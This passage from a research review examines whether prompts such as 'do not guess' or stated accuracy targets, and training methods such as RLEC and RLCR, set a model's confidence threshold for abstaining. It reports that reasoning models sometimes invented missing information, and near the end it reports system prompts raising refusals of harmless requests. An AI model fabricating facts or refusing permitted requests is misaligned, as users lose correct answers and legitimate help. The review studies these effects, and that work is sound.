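These figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 26% to 10% of all questions, and right answers from about 55% to 41%. The answers the model gave at the 10% target but withheld at the 90% target would have been right a little under half the time, compared with 68% for all its answers at the 10% target. So the model tended to withhold answers that were more likely to be wrong, although its accuracy at the 90% target was still only 81%.

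A finer test used problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with targets one percentage point apart. As the target rose, the model abstained steadily more often, and its accuracy on the problems it answered generally met or exceeded the target. The trend continued up to 95%, beyond the range used in training. The model seems to have learned to adjust gradually to the number rather than switch between a few modes such as "cautious" and "bold".

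The model did much worse on SimpleQA Verified, a version of SimpleQA. When it had to answer every question, it got only 4.75% right. The researchers also measured how far its selective accuracy (its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer) fell below each target from 0 to 90%, counting the shortfall as zero when it met the target. The average shortfall was 38 percentage points, compared with 37 for a larger model with 30 billion parameters.

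Despite the shortfall, training did teach the 4B model to respond to the target. The researchers also computed a score in which a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t and an abstention earns 0. Answering every SimpleQA question would have scored about −.40 on average over the ten targets, and never answering would have scored 0. The model scored −.11, so it withheld many wrong answers but still gave too many. Even after training, it had no reliable sense of which obscure facts it knew.

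### Other reasons training can fail

Restoring the division made abstention nearly the same at every target again, which supports the researchers' explanation. Doubling the group size to 16 responses while keeping the division and the original rewards didn't help. But removing the division was not enough by itself. With b fixed at 1, the model again failed to distinguish the targets. With b fixed at 0, it distinguished them early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b at 0.5, it took about 400 training steps to distinguish them.

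The gradual schedule is less clearly necessary. Fixing b at 0.5 gave a slightly better final score (.222 against .214) and a smaller average shortfall, while the schedule gave slightly higher accuracy when the model had to answer. Each version had only one training run, so differences this small could be due to chance.

Two other studies also left out the division and found much weaker effects. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10, stating the penalty in each prompt. The model abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate increased by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the five separate models. A model trained on the average penalty of 3.6 performed slightly better, which suggests that the single model had mostly learned one compromise threshold. Still, the single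 model did respond weakly to the stated penalty, so RLEC was not the first method to make a model at all sensitive to the prompt.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, by Terven and colleagues, used the equivalent of b = 1 to train Qwen3-14B on factual questions. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by only 2.0 percentage points. In a control where the stated threshold varied but the reward always assumed 75%, coverage fell by 2.2 points. The model's slight response to the stated threshold therefore didn't depend on being rewarded for following it.

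Terven and colleagues point out that the signal can disappear even without division. With b = 1, if every response in a group is an answer, changing t shifts all the rewards equally, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. The model can then learn what a higher threshold requires only from groups that mix answers and abstentions.

The amount of training may matter too. Terven and colleagues used about 12,000 sampled responses per model, while the RLEC settings imply about 1.2 million. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model for 150 steps, compared with nearly 600 for RLEC. These studies also used different questions, prompts and models, so the comparison can't show which difference was decisive.

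### Applying the threshold outside the model

Another approach is to train a model to report its confidence accurately and let a separate rule withhold any answer below the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed such a method, called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1, and earns:

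reward = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model with a 70% chance of being right gets the highest expected reward, .49, by reporting a confidence of .7. Reporting .9 would lower its expected reward to .45.

This reward is closely related to the one for stated targets. Suppose an external rule gives the answer only when c is at least t, and scores it y − t. Averaging over all targets from 0 to 1 gives:

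∫₀ᶜ (y − t) dt = cy − c²/2

Doubling this gives 2cy − c², which equals y − (c − y)² because y is 0 or 1. Each RLCR reward therefore covers every possible threshold, while Explicit Risk Thresholding tests one randomly chosen threshold at a time. Wu, Liu and colleagues switched to this kind of training after their first method failed.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions. Compared with training only for correctness, RLCR cut calibration error from .37 to .03 and raised the AUROC of stated confidence from .50 to .69, with nearly the same accuracy. The improvement in calibration carried over only partly to six other kinds of questions, where the error was .21 with RLCR, .46 with correctness-only training, and .40 for the original model.

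The RLEC researchers compared the two approaches, using the same score as before and pooling all the test questions:

| Method | Score, 4B model | Score, 30B model | Average shortfall, 4B | Average shortfall, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training for correctness only | .167 | .195 | 4.9 points | 4.5 points |
| RLCR with an external threshold | .235 | .236 | 9.0 points | 2.5 points |
| RLEC with the target in the prompt | .214 | .261 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points |

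RLCR scored higher with the smaller model and RLEC with the larger one. RLCR's large shortfall at 4B is probably an artefact of how the researchers calculated accuracy. They counted it as zero if a model gave no answers at a target, so a model that met every other target but gave no answers at 90% would have an average shortfall of exactly 9 points.

At 30B, the two methods made similar numbers of errors when they answered the same share of questions, so RLEC was not much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its main advantage was that it could answer a smaller share of questions and adjust that share more finely. The RLCR model reported confidence only in multiples of 0.1, so moving the external threshold from 71% to 79% would have no effect.

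When a model reports only a few distinct confidence values, a small change in an external threshold can also sharply change its coverage, the share of problems it answers. Mohamadi and colleagues applied such a threshold to an RLCR model. Coverage stayed at about 87% when they raised the threshold from 67% to 83%, but fell to 45% when they raised it to 91%. The model they trained specifically for the 91% threshold answered 66% of problems with nearly the same number of errors. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem by rewarding both finer distinctions between confidence values and scores that preserve coverage at the user's chosen level of risk.

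The timing of a confidence report also matters. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to give one confidence estimate before reasoning and another after answering. The first should match how often the model's attempts at the question succeed, and the second should match whether this particular answer is right. On a set of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had less than half the calibration error of the best single-estimate method.

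A separate model can also supply the confidence. Terven and colleagues trained a second version of Qwen3-14B to estimate the chance that each of the original model's answers was right, then withheld answers whose estimate was at or below the threshold. Compared with applying a threshold to the original model's rescaled P(True), this raised coverage on trivia questions from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among the answers given from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second set of questions, it also improved the average score, but never answering would still have scored higher. Because the threshold is applied outside the model, raising it never increases coverage.

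### What this means for an untrained instruction

RLEC shows that a number in a prompt can work as a confidence threshold if training rewards the model for treating it as one. It doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect, since a model trained only for correctness barely changed its behaviour when the number in the same prompts changed.

It is also unclear whether the number changes only the threshold, because the researchers did not measure whether the model's confidence in a given answer stayed the same when the target changed.

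RLEC's prompt included "do not guess" at every target, so those words can't explain why the model abstained more at 90% than at 10%. A developer could train a model to treat "be accurate" as a stricter threshold by penalizing errors more heavily on prompts that contain it. The RLEC model wasn't trained this way, and it learned from a single prompt template, so even its response to a percentage might not carry over to other wordings.

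## General instructions to be accurate, careful or truthful

Instructions that state no percentage or penalty differ in how much guidance they give the model for when it is unsure. "Be accurate" sets a standard for the answer without mentioning the option of declining. "Do not guess" rules out guessing but doesn't specify what to do instead. "If you don't know, say 'I don't know'" permits abstention and supplies the wording. A longer instruction can list the situations that call for abstention, such as a question with a false premise.

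Whether the prompt offers abstention matters a great deal, because models rarely abstain on their own. Zong and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 8B the 14,267 questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions that includes many about obscure subjects. When the prompt just told them to answer, they answered 97%, 99.9% and 96% of the questions, although between 44% and 68% of those answers were wrong. An instruction that doesn't mention abstention would have to overcome this habit before it could work as a confidence threshold. (The study's appendix lists GPT-5 mini under the name "gpt-5.5" without explanation, so it is not certain which model produced those results.)

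The experiments below test permission to abstain, principles such as "Always tell the truth", a warning to be careful, and descriptions of when to abstain. These are similar to the instructions "be accurate" and "do not hallucinate", but none of the experiments adds either of those instructions alone to a prompt.

### A guess after every abstention

Zong and colleagues used the two-stage test described earlier, in which a model must give its best guess after each "I don't know". They summarised the result as a difference:

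J = share of wrong answers withheld − share of right answers withheld

A model that abstains at random has a J of about 0, and one that withholds every wrong answer and no right ones has a J of 1. In the earlier example of ten questions, a threshold of .75 gives a J of .87 − .44 = .43.

J depends on how much the model withholds as well as on how well it recognises its errors, so a higher J doesn't necessarily mean that the model recognises them better. With the same ten confidences, for example, J is .46 at a threshold of .55 and .26 at .88.

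The test may also encourage abstention because its prompt specifies in advance that the model will follow "I don't know" with a guess in the same response. The user therefore still gets an answer, whereas in an ordinary conversation "I don't know" would leave them without one.

### Permission to say "I don't know"

The simplest prompt in the study told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know the answer. It had very different effects on the three models:

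| Model | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Accuracy with guesses included | Withheld guesses that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 29% | 78% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70% | 68% | 57% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.2% | 88% | About a third | About two thirds |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates. In all three models most of the withheld guesses were wrong, but this needs to be compared with how often each model's answers were wrong in general. Permission to abstain made Llama withhold nearly everything. It gave only about 30 answers to more than 14,000 questions, so its withheld guesses were wrong about as often as its answers in general.

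GPT-5 mini was more selective. It withheld 88% of its wrong answers, which made the answers it did give more accurate, but it also withheld 53% of its right ones. Random abstention at the same rate would have withheld 71% of each. Gemini withheld 47% of its wrong answers and 16% of its right ones.

On SimpleQA Verified, a harder set of questions, the same permission separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The share of questions GPT-5 mini answered fell from 100% to 16%, but 82% of those answers were still wrong, compared with 87% when it answered everything. About 90% of the guesses it withheld were also wrong, mainly because it could answer so few of the questions correctly.

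These results make it hard to assign a particular threshold to the phrase "if you don't know". People use it for anything from having no idea to being slightly unsure, and the three models evidently responded to it in different ways. The small open models Moon tested also abstained more when simply permitted to than when given a stated target of 75%.

### Points that imply a threshold of 70%

The study's full prompt, called I-CALM, has three parts. It gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". It asks the model for a confidence between 0 and 1. The system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions to the model, includes five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence.

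The points imply a threshold. An error loses one point, as in TruthRL, and the expected score for answering is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right. Abstaining earns 0.4, so answering has the higher expected score only when p is above 70%. In general, with a penalty of L for an error and a reward of r for abstaining, the threshold is (L + r)/(1 + L).

If a model answered only when its calibrated confidence was above 70%, more than 70% of its answers would be right. With the full prompt, 64% of GPT-5 mini's answers were right, 68% of Gemini's and 48% of Llama's. Under the stated scoring, they would have earned .34, .37 and .21 points per question, all less than the .40 for never answering. The plain permission, which didn't mention points, would have earned GPT-5 mini about .45 and brought its behaviour closer to a 70% threshold than the full prompt did.

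Zong and colleagues also varied the points, and the results show how little their size mattered to GPT-5 mini:

| Penalty for an error | Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage without the principles | Coverage with the principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 40% | 76.4% | 67.7% |
| 0 | 0.6 | 60% | 73.5% | 62.5% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% | 73.7% | 67.2% |
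| 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 68.8% | 58.9% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 70% | 68.9% | 56.4% |
| 1 | 0.6 | 80% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 90% | 64.8% | 60.5% |

Without the principles, raising the implied threshold from 20% to 90% reduced coverage by only 12 percentage points. Payoff schemes that imply the same threshold could also produce different coverage. At a 60% threshold, the model answered 73.5% of the questions when errors had no penalty and 68.8% when each error lost a point.

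The model seems to have responded mainly to whether the prompt mentioned a reward for abstaining. With a penalty of 1 and no such reward, it answered 84.8% of the questions. Adding a reward of 0.2 lowered this to 68.8%, and doubling the reward had no further effect.

Results with more extreme payoffs support the same conclusion. A penalty of 100 points for an error implies a threshold above 99%, but GPT-5 mini still answered 69% of the questions, as many as with a penalty of 1. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, abstaining was always the better choice, yet the published rates imply that the model still answered about 43% of the time. No other payoffs changed its behaviour as much, so the reward for abstaining has some influence, but the model clearly wasn't calculating the threshold. It behaved like the models that ignored large penalties in the experiments by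 Wang and colleagues.

### Asking for a confidence rating

The researchers removed one part of the full prompt at a time to see what each contributed in GPT-5 mini. The last row gives the plain permission for comparison.

| Prompt | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 56% | 36% | .44 |
| Without the points | 76% | 43% | .33 |
| Without the confidence rating | 25% | 26% | .30 |
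| Without the principles | 69% | 42% | .38 |
| Permission only | 29% | 22% | .35 |

The request for a confidence rating had the largest effect on coverage, making GPT-5 mini answer more questions. Without that request, the model answered about as few questions as with permission alone, even though the prompt still contained the points and the principles.

Zong and colleagues suggest that rating its confidence makes the model assess itself, which keeps it from abstaining indiscriminately. A simpler possibility is that the model has less need to say "I don't know" when it can give an answer tentatively, for example with a confidence of .4. The drop in J from .44 to .30 doesn't show which explanation is right, because J can fall by that much when a model withholds more answers with no change in its confidence.

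Either way, in a test of "be accurate", asking for a confidence rating in the same response as the answer may change the abstention rate more than the instruction does. Collecting the rating in a separate call, as Kumaran and colleagues did, avoids this.

### "Always tell the truth"

One of the five principles is "Always tell the truth. Do not lie or deceive." It is the closest of these instructions to "be accurate", but not equivalent, because a person who gives a wrong answer in good faith hasn't lied. Zong and colleagues tested each principle separately in GPT-5 mini and always included the points and the confidence rating in the prompt. The coverage figures here are calculated from their published total scores.

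| Principle in the prompt | Coverage | Accuracy of answers given | Accuracy with guesses included |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 58.2% | 44.5% |
| Always tell the truth | 59% | 62.1% | 43.8% |
| Respect and humility | 59% | 62.1% | 43.5% |
| No assumptions without evidence | 56% | 63.5% | 38.6% |
| Responsibility for one's words | 63% | 60.5% | 42.5% |
| Reason, clarity and understanding | 60% | 61.7% | 43.8% |
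| All five | 56% | 64.5% | 45.0% |

Telling GPT-5 mini to "always tell the truth" reduced coverage by 10 percentage points and raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by 4 points. Accuracy with guesses included stayed about the same, so the instruction didn't improve the answers themselves. However, the model ran with minimal reasoning effort, which gave it little opportunity to check its answers more carefully.

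The withdrawn answers were wrong more often than the rest. Wrong answers fell from about 29% of all questions to 22%, and right answers fell from 40% to 36%. Wrong answers made up roughly 64% of the net reduction, compared with the 42% expected if answers had been withheld at random. A higher confidence threshold would produce this pattern, but so would lower confidence in every answer. The researchers collected confidence ratings under each prompt but didn't report whether the rating for a given answer changed.

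The model may not have been responding to the meaning of the words. "Treat all topics with respect and humility" had the same effect as the principle about truth, and "Honor reason, clarity, and understanding" had nearly the same effect, though it is not an instruction to be cautious. Perhaps any solemn list of values makes this model more reserved. The experiment had no control with an equally long system prompt about something unrelated.

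Multiplying all the points by 10, 100 or 1,000 leaves the implied threshold at 70%, so it shouldn't change coverage. But with the full prompt, coverage ranged from 51% to 58% across these versions. An effect of 10 percentage points is only slightly larger than this variation.

The principle about evidence exposes a weakness in the two-stage test. When the prompt contained this principle, accuracy counting guesses fell by 6 points, and only about 6% of the guesses after "I don't know" were right, compared with 14% when the prompt contained no principles. The principle may have made the model less likely to guess even when the prompt required it. If so, a forced guess is a poor measure of what the model would have answered, and the test exaggerates how many withheld answers were wrong. Comparing the model's answers with and without the instruction, as above, avoids this problem.

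The same comparison is possible for all five principles together in three models:

| Model | Coverage without and with the principles | Wrong answers among those given without the principles | Wrong answers in the net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 69% → 56% | 42% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84% → 71% | 40% | 78% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78% → 45% | 65% | 83% |

In each model, the principles removed a much larger share of wrong answers than random withholding would have. In Gemini and Llama, they also reduced coverage more than the reward for abstaining did. That reward, 0.4 points, lowered Gemini's coverage by only 1 percentage point.

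Results on easier questions are further evidence that the full prompt doesn't make models reluctant to answer questions of every kind. On TriviaQA, where GPT-5 mini was right about 85% of the time, the five models tested still answered 84% to 98% of questions with the full prompt, and they kept at least 93% of their right answers. They would have lost more right answers if the prompt had made them generally inclined to decline.

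But the models did not apply the same threshold to their chance of being right for all three question sets. With the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 74% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified, where 13% of its answers were right, but only 56% of those in PopQA, where 64% were right. Gemini and Llama also answered a larger share of the harder questions. The principles may have raised a threshold on some internal signal that tracks accuracy within PopQA but tracks it much less well on other questions. One candidate is a signal of familiarity with the subject, like the one that helps control refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

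In a possibly related result, adding the principles increased GPT-5 mini's caution more for obscure subjects than for well-known ones, even when its answers were right. The researchers sorted the PopQA answers by how often people viewed the corresponding Wikipedia pages. On the least-viewed third, the principles raised the share of wrong answers withheld by 17 points and the share of right answers withheld by 13 points. On the most-viewed third, the increases were 13 and 9 points. A confidence threshold could also produce this pattern if the model was less sure of its right answers about obscure subjects.

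### A warning to be careful

Kumaran compared two prompts, one with the cautionary warning described earlier and one without it. Both let the model either commit to an answer it had already given or abstain, so the comparison is better suited to isolating an instruction's effect on caution.

The warning couldn't improve the answer, which was already fixed, or change its wording, because the model replied with a single letter. The remaining explanations are that the warning raised the model's confidence threshold, lowered its confidence, or made it more reluctant to answer regardless of its confidence.

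This table shows what four models did on factual multiple-choice questions when the prompt included the warning. The last column is calculated from the abstention rates.

| Model | Abstained on right answers | Abstained on wrong answers | Accuracy of all answers | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1% | 84.6% | 63.7% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.2% | 75.1% | 53.8% | 63.9% |
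| Gemma 4 31B | 14.1% | 16.9% | 57.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.8% | 13.1% | 64.8% | 66.4% |

Given the same warning, Qwen answered more than 90% of the questions and GPT-4o answered fewer than 30%, so the wording doesn't set the same level of caution across models. In Gemma 4, abstention was barely related to whether the answer was right.

For GPT-4o, the published figures allow a test of blanket reluctance. Token confidence, which Kumaran measured before the model saw either prompt, predicted its decisions under the warning with an AUROC of .84. Suppose the warning had raised its abstention rate from 34.6% to 72.2% only by adding abstentions at random. The additional ones would then make up 52% of all the abstentions, and confidence would predict them no better than chance. Even if confidence predicted the other 48% perfectly, the AUROC would be at most

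.48 × 1 + .52 × .5 = .74

The actual value is well above this limit, so the warning must have added abstentions mainly where GPT-4o was less confident. Either a higher threshold or lower confidence would have this effect.

Even so, more than half of the abstentions that the warning added were on answers that were right. Without the warning, GPT-4o already abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so wrong answers made up at least 36% of its abstentions, or 12.6% of all questions. With the warning, it withheld wrong answers on 30.7% of all questions. The warning therefore increased the share of questions with a withheld wrong answer by at most 18 points, while it increased total abstention by 38 points.

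The warning evidently changed how often models abstained far more than it changed what their abstention was based on. Stated confidence predicted abstention better than it predicted correctness, by a median AUROC difference of .13 with the warning and .16 without it. For token confidence, the difference was close to zero in both cases.

### Descriptions of when to abstain

Developers often write longer instructions that describe when a model should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested one such instruction on questions that a model shouldn't answer directly because they have no known answer, lack essential information or rest on a false assumption. The system prompt told the model to say "I don't know" instead of guessing if there was too little evidence for a definite answer, and to ask for clarification if a question was nonsensical, underspecified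 or based on a mistaken assumption.

With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained on more of the questions where they should have. Precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, did not fall significantly. This suggests that the models didn't start declining everything, but precision can stay the same even when a model declines more of the questions it should answer. For example, if a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 6 of 100 answerable ones, its precision is 91%. If those figures rise to 80 and 8, its precision is still 91%.

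A more basic problem is that these questions test whether a model notices missing information, rather than whether it applies a confidence threshold to its answers. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 milligrams per kilogram. A model can be certain about the arithmetic and still need to ask what the dog weighs. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that the system prompt addresses models' underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty.

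Their definition of abstention is also broad. A response counts if it expresses enough uncertainty or points out a problem with the question, even if it then gives a partial answer. Some of the improvement could therefore come from added caveats, which this report would count as a change of wording. Another language model judged the responses by this definition and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

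*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested a shorter rule on a smaller scale, telling three older OpenAI models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. On 50 questions, most with missing, irrelevant or conflicting evidence, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 30–50% across the three models to 0–6%. But GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each withheld one of the ten answers that the evidence supported.

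In a second test, Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions, without supporting documents, from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. GPT-4o answered all 100 without an instruction to abstain and abstained on all 100 with it. GPT-3.5 Turbo abstained on 62 when given the instruction. Hintsanen counted every abstention as correct because the prompts contained no evidence.

By that standard GPT-4o followed the rule perfectly, but the result also shows that such a rule is very different from a confidence threshold. GPT-4o would have known the answers to many of these questions, and with a confidence threshold it would have given at least some of them. An instruction to answer only from evidence can therefore suit a model that looks up documents but make the same model useless when it has to answer from memory.

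### Longer reasoning

"Be accurate" might also improve answers by making a model reason for longer. Kirichenko and colleagues examined how additional reasoning affects abstention, but they didn't test whether an instruction makes a model reason for longer.

The researchers set limits of between 512 and 4,096 tokens on the reasoning of s1.1, a model with 32 billion parameters. With more reasoning, the model answered more of the answerable mathematics and science questions correctly. But when essential information was removed from the questions, more reasoning didn't make it abstain more often, and in some cases it abstained less. In some examples, the model invented the missing information and then used it to solve the problem.

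Training for reasoning had a similar effect. The table compares two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from, averaged over the benchmark:

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention where appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, trained from it to reason | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 70B, trained from it to reason | 81% | 46% |

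The reasoning models' written reasoning often contained doubts, but the models gave a definite answer anyway. So the relevant information was sometimes in the text but didn't affect whether they answered.

Results for OpenAI's o1 were less consistent. On science questions with missing information, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high. On two sets of math questions, reasoning effort made a difference of at most 3 percentage points.

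All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since changed how they train models to reason, so the size of the effect may be different now. The questions were also impossible to answer as written, whereas users who ask for accuracy usually have answerable questions. On answerable questions, longer reasoning could raise both accuracy and confidence, which would give the model good reason to answer more often. To test whether "be accurate" affects answers by lengthening the reasoning, an experimenter would have to measure reasoning length with and without the instruction, then compare the answers with that length held fixed.

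## Do prompts move the threshold or improve discrimination?

A cautious prompt can make a model withhold more answers, and the extra withheld answers are often wrong. The model may now require more confidence before answering, or it may have become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each of these changes.

### Two measures from two rates

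Both measures start from the same two rates. For a model that can withhold answers, the hit rate H is the share of its right answers that it gives, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of its wrong answers that it gives. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(.5) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. The theory assumes confidence in right answers follows one bell curve and confidence in wrong answers follows another of equal width. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d prime"), which measures discrimination. The criterion c is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The model leans towards withholding when c is positive and towards answering when c is negative.

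Suppose a model would get 100 of 200 questions right if it had to answer them all. With no instruction, it gives 84 of its right answers and 50 of its wrong ones, and declines to answer the rest. The table compares an instruction that only raises its threshold with one that only improves its discrimination.

| | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Accuracy of answers given | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
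| No instruction | 84 | 50 | 63% | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Higher threshold | 53 | 18 | 75% | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| Better discrimination | 93 | 31 | 75% | 2.0 | −0.5 |

Both instructions raise accuracy to 75%, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. The user gets 31 fewer right answers with the higher threshold and nine more with better discrimination. The measure J that Zong and colleagues used for targeted abstention equals H − F.

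Real models can also have similar accuracy but opposite faults, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows. On When2Call, a test of how well models decide when to call an external tool, Gemma 2 9B scored 65% and Phi-3.5-mini 64%, with equal weight given to cases that needed the tool and cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have.

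### One offset behind 90 results

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measured how much a prompt changes the threshold and discrimination in a logic task. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the other half had one change that made them invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%.

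The model's logits still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones. When a model must choose between two words, its choice depends on the margin between their logits:

margin = logit of "YES" − logit of "NO"

Qwen answers "YES" whenever the margin is above zero, which it was for every question. The margin was still usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUROC of .89. On average it was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, a distance Villuri and colleagues call the offset.

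The researchers corrected the model's answers by subtracting about 2.93 from every margin. Suppose a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one has 2.5. The model accepts both, but after the subtraction the margins are 0.57 and −0.43, and it accepts only the valid one. This raised accuracy from 50% to 81% on types of logical argument that they had not used to choose the number. The subtraction doesn't change the order of the margins, so the whole gain came from moving the threshold.

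The researchers then tested five models with up to 8 billion parameters on 24 versions of the prompt, which differed in phrasing, answer words and the order of the options. The answer words had a relevant meaning, as "YES" and "NO" do, in 90 of the 120 model-prompt combinations. Across these 90, accuracy fell along a single curve as the offset moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −.93. The AUROC of the margin varied much less. In Phi-3.5-mini, for example, it stayed between .954 and .968.

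Part of this result follows from the design. Half the conclusions are valid, so a model that always gives the same answer is right half the time, and a large offset has to push accuracy towards 50%. The more informative finding is that changing the wording had little effect on how well the margin ranked the conclusions.

The best correction also depended on the prompt. When the offsets of two phrasings differed by two standard deviations, a correction fitted to one gave only 63 to 75% accuracy on the other. So two prompts may have very different thresholds before the same instruction is added to them.

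Adding four worked examples to the prompt had much the same effect as the subtraction. The offset fell from 4.64 standard deviations to .01 and accuracy rose to 82%, but AUROC rose only from .880 to .893. The examples also reordered some questions (the rank correlation between the old and new margins was .79), but the net improvement in discrimination was small.

Two other changes affected discrimination, not just the threshold. When a model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of meaningful words, its ranking of the conclusions could reverse. In one arrangement, a 4-billion-parameter model's margin had an AUROC of .03, which means it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards, and no threshold could correct that. Letting Qwen3-0.6B reason in writing raised its accuracy to 90%, well above the 81% it reached with the corrected threshold. If "be accurate" makes a model reason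 for longer, it could improve discrimination in the same way.

### Responding to a stated base rate

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) deliberately shifted models' criterion. Six open base models and their post-trained assistant versions judged whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some prompts also stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. A higher stated share should make a model more likely to answer "AI" but no better at recognising AI texts.

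In many comparisons, the model gave almost every text the same answer whatever the prompt stated, so its criterion had no room to move. In the 14 comparisons without this problem, raising the stated share from 20% to 80% shifted the criterion reliably in all 14 and d′ in only three. The separation was less clean across all 72 comparisons, where d′ changed reliably in 28, though in no consistent direction. (Laubrock calculated d′ from the ranking of the models' preferences, as √2 × z(AUROC), so it could change even when the answers didn't.)

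The size of the shift was often wrong. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moves the prior odds of "AI" from 1:4 to 4:1, so it should multiply a model's odds by 16, which adds ln 16 = 2.77 to its log-odds. The base models' log-odds rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, while those of five of the six post-trained models rose by 3.67 to 10.93.

Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability that a text came from an AI rather than a person. If the prompt then states that 80% of the texts come from an AI, that probability should rise to 80%. If the shifts are symmetrical around an even split, the weakest response would raise it only to about 52%, and the strongest to over 99%.

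The size of the over-reaction also depended on wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, the shift fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the prompt named the share of human texts first. The post-trained models also gave more extreme log-odds in general, which explains part of their stronger response. Still, a model can move its criterion in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and the same could happen with a request for accuracy.

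### What a threshold can't explain

Laubrock also compared the models' answers with probes of their activations. The probes separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper passages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Many of the models' own answers had a d′ near zero, and some were clearly negative. The post-trained Qwen3 8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper passages, so it tended to favour "AI" more for human texts than for AI texts.

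A misplaced threshold can't produce a negative d′, because moving a threshold doesn't change how a model ranks the texts. Laubrock makes this point against Villuri and colleagues' explanation. But the offset they describe can still be the main problem in their logic task, where the margin ranked most conclusions correctly.

A negative d′ doesn't show that a model knows the answer and misreports it. A probe trained on the newspaper passages also tended to score human-written chat messages as more AI-like than AI-written ones, so signs of AI writing in one kind of text can be signs of human writing in another. The models may have relied on the same signs in every kind of text.

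Putting sixteen labelled examples in the prompt reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 tests on chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. In the logic task, examples mainly moved the threshold, because the model already ranked the conclusions well. Examples can improve discrimination when they show a model which cues to use, but "be accurate" contains no such information.

### Instructions to refuse or to doubt

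Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested system prompts more like those developers write. They gave thirteen models harmful and harmless requests under eight kinds of prompt. Here a hit is refusing a harmful request and a false alarm is refusing a harmless one, so a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

The criterion averaged .30 under prompts that emphasised refusing and .55 under prompts that emphasised answering, and it was lower under the refusal prompts in all 13 models. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, lowering the criterion from .55 to .30 would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless requests from 4% to 7%. More explicit prompts also lowered the criterion, from .51 to .36, while d′ stayed at about 2.4. However, the evidence about the three frontier models in the study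 is limited because they answered only 28 to 30 requests under each prompt.

One kind of prompt told models to answer only when the evidence supported it, which is close to a general accuracy instruction. These prompts gave a slightly lower d′ (2.25) than prompts to answer directly (2.46). The difference may come from the scoring rather than worse judgement, because Gupta and Tanwisuth counted a clarifying question as not refusing. A prompt that led a model to ask clarifying questions about harmful requests instead of refusing them would therefore lower d′.

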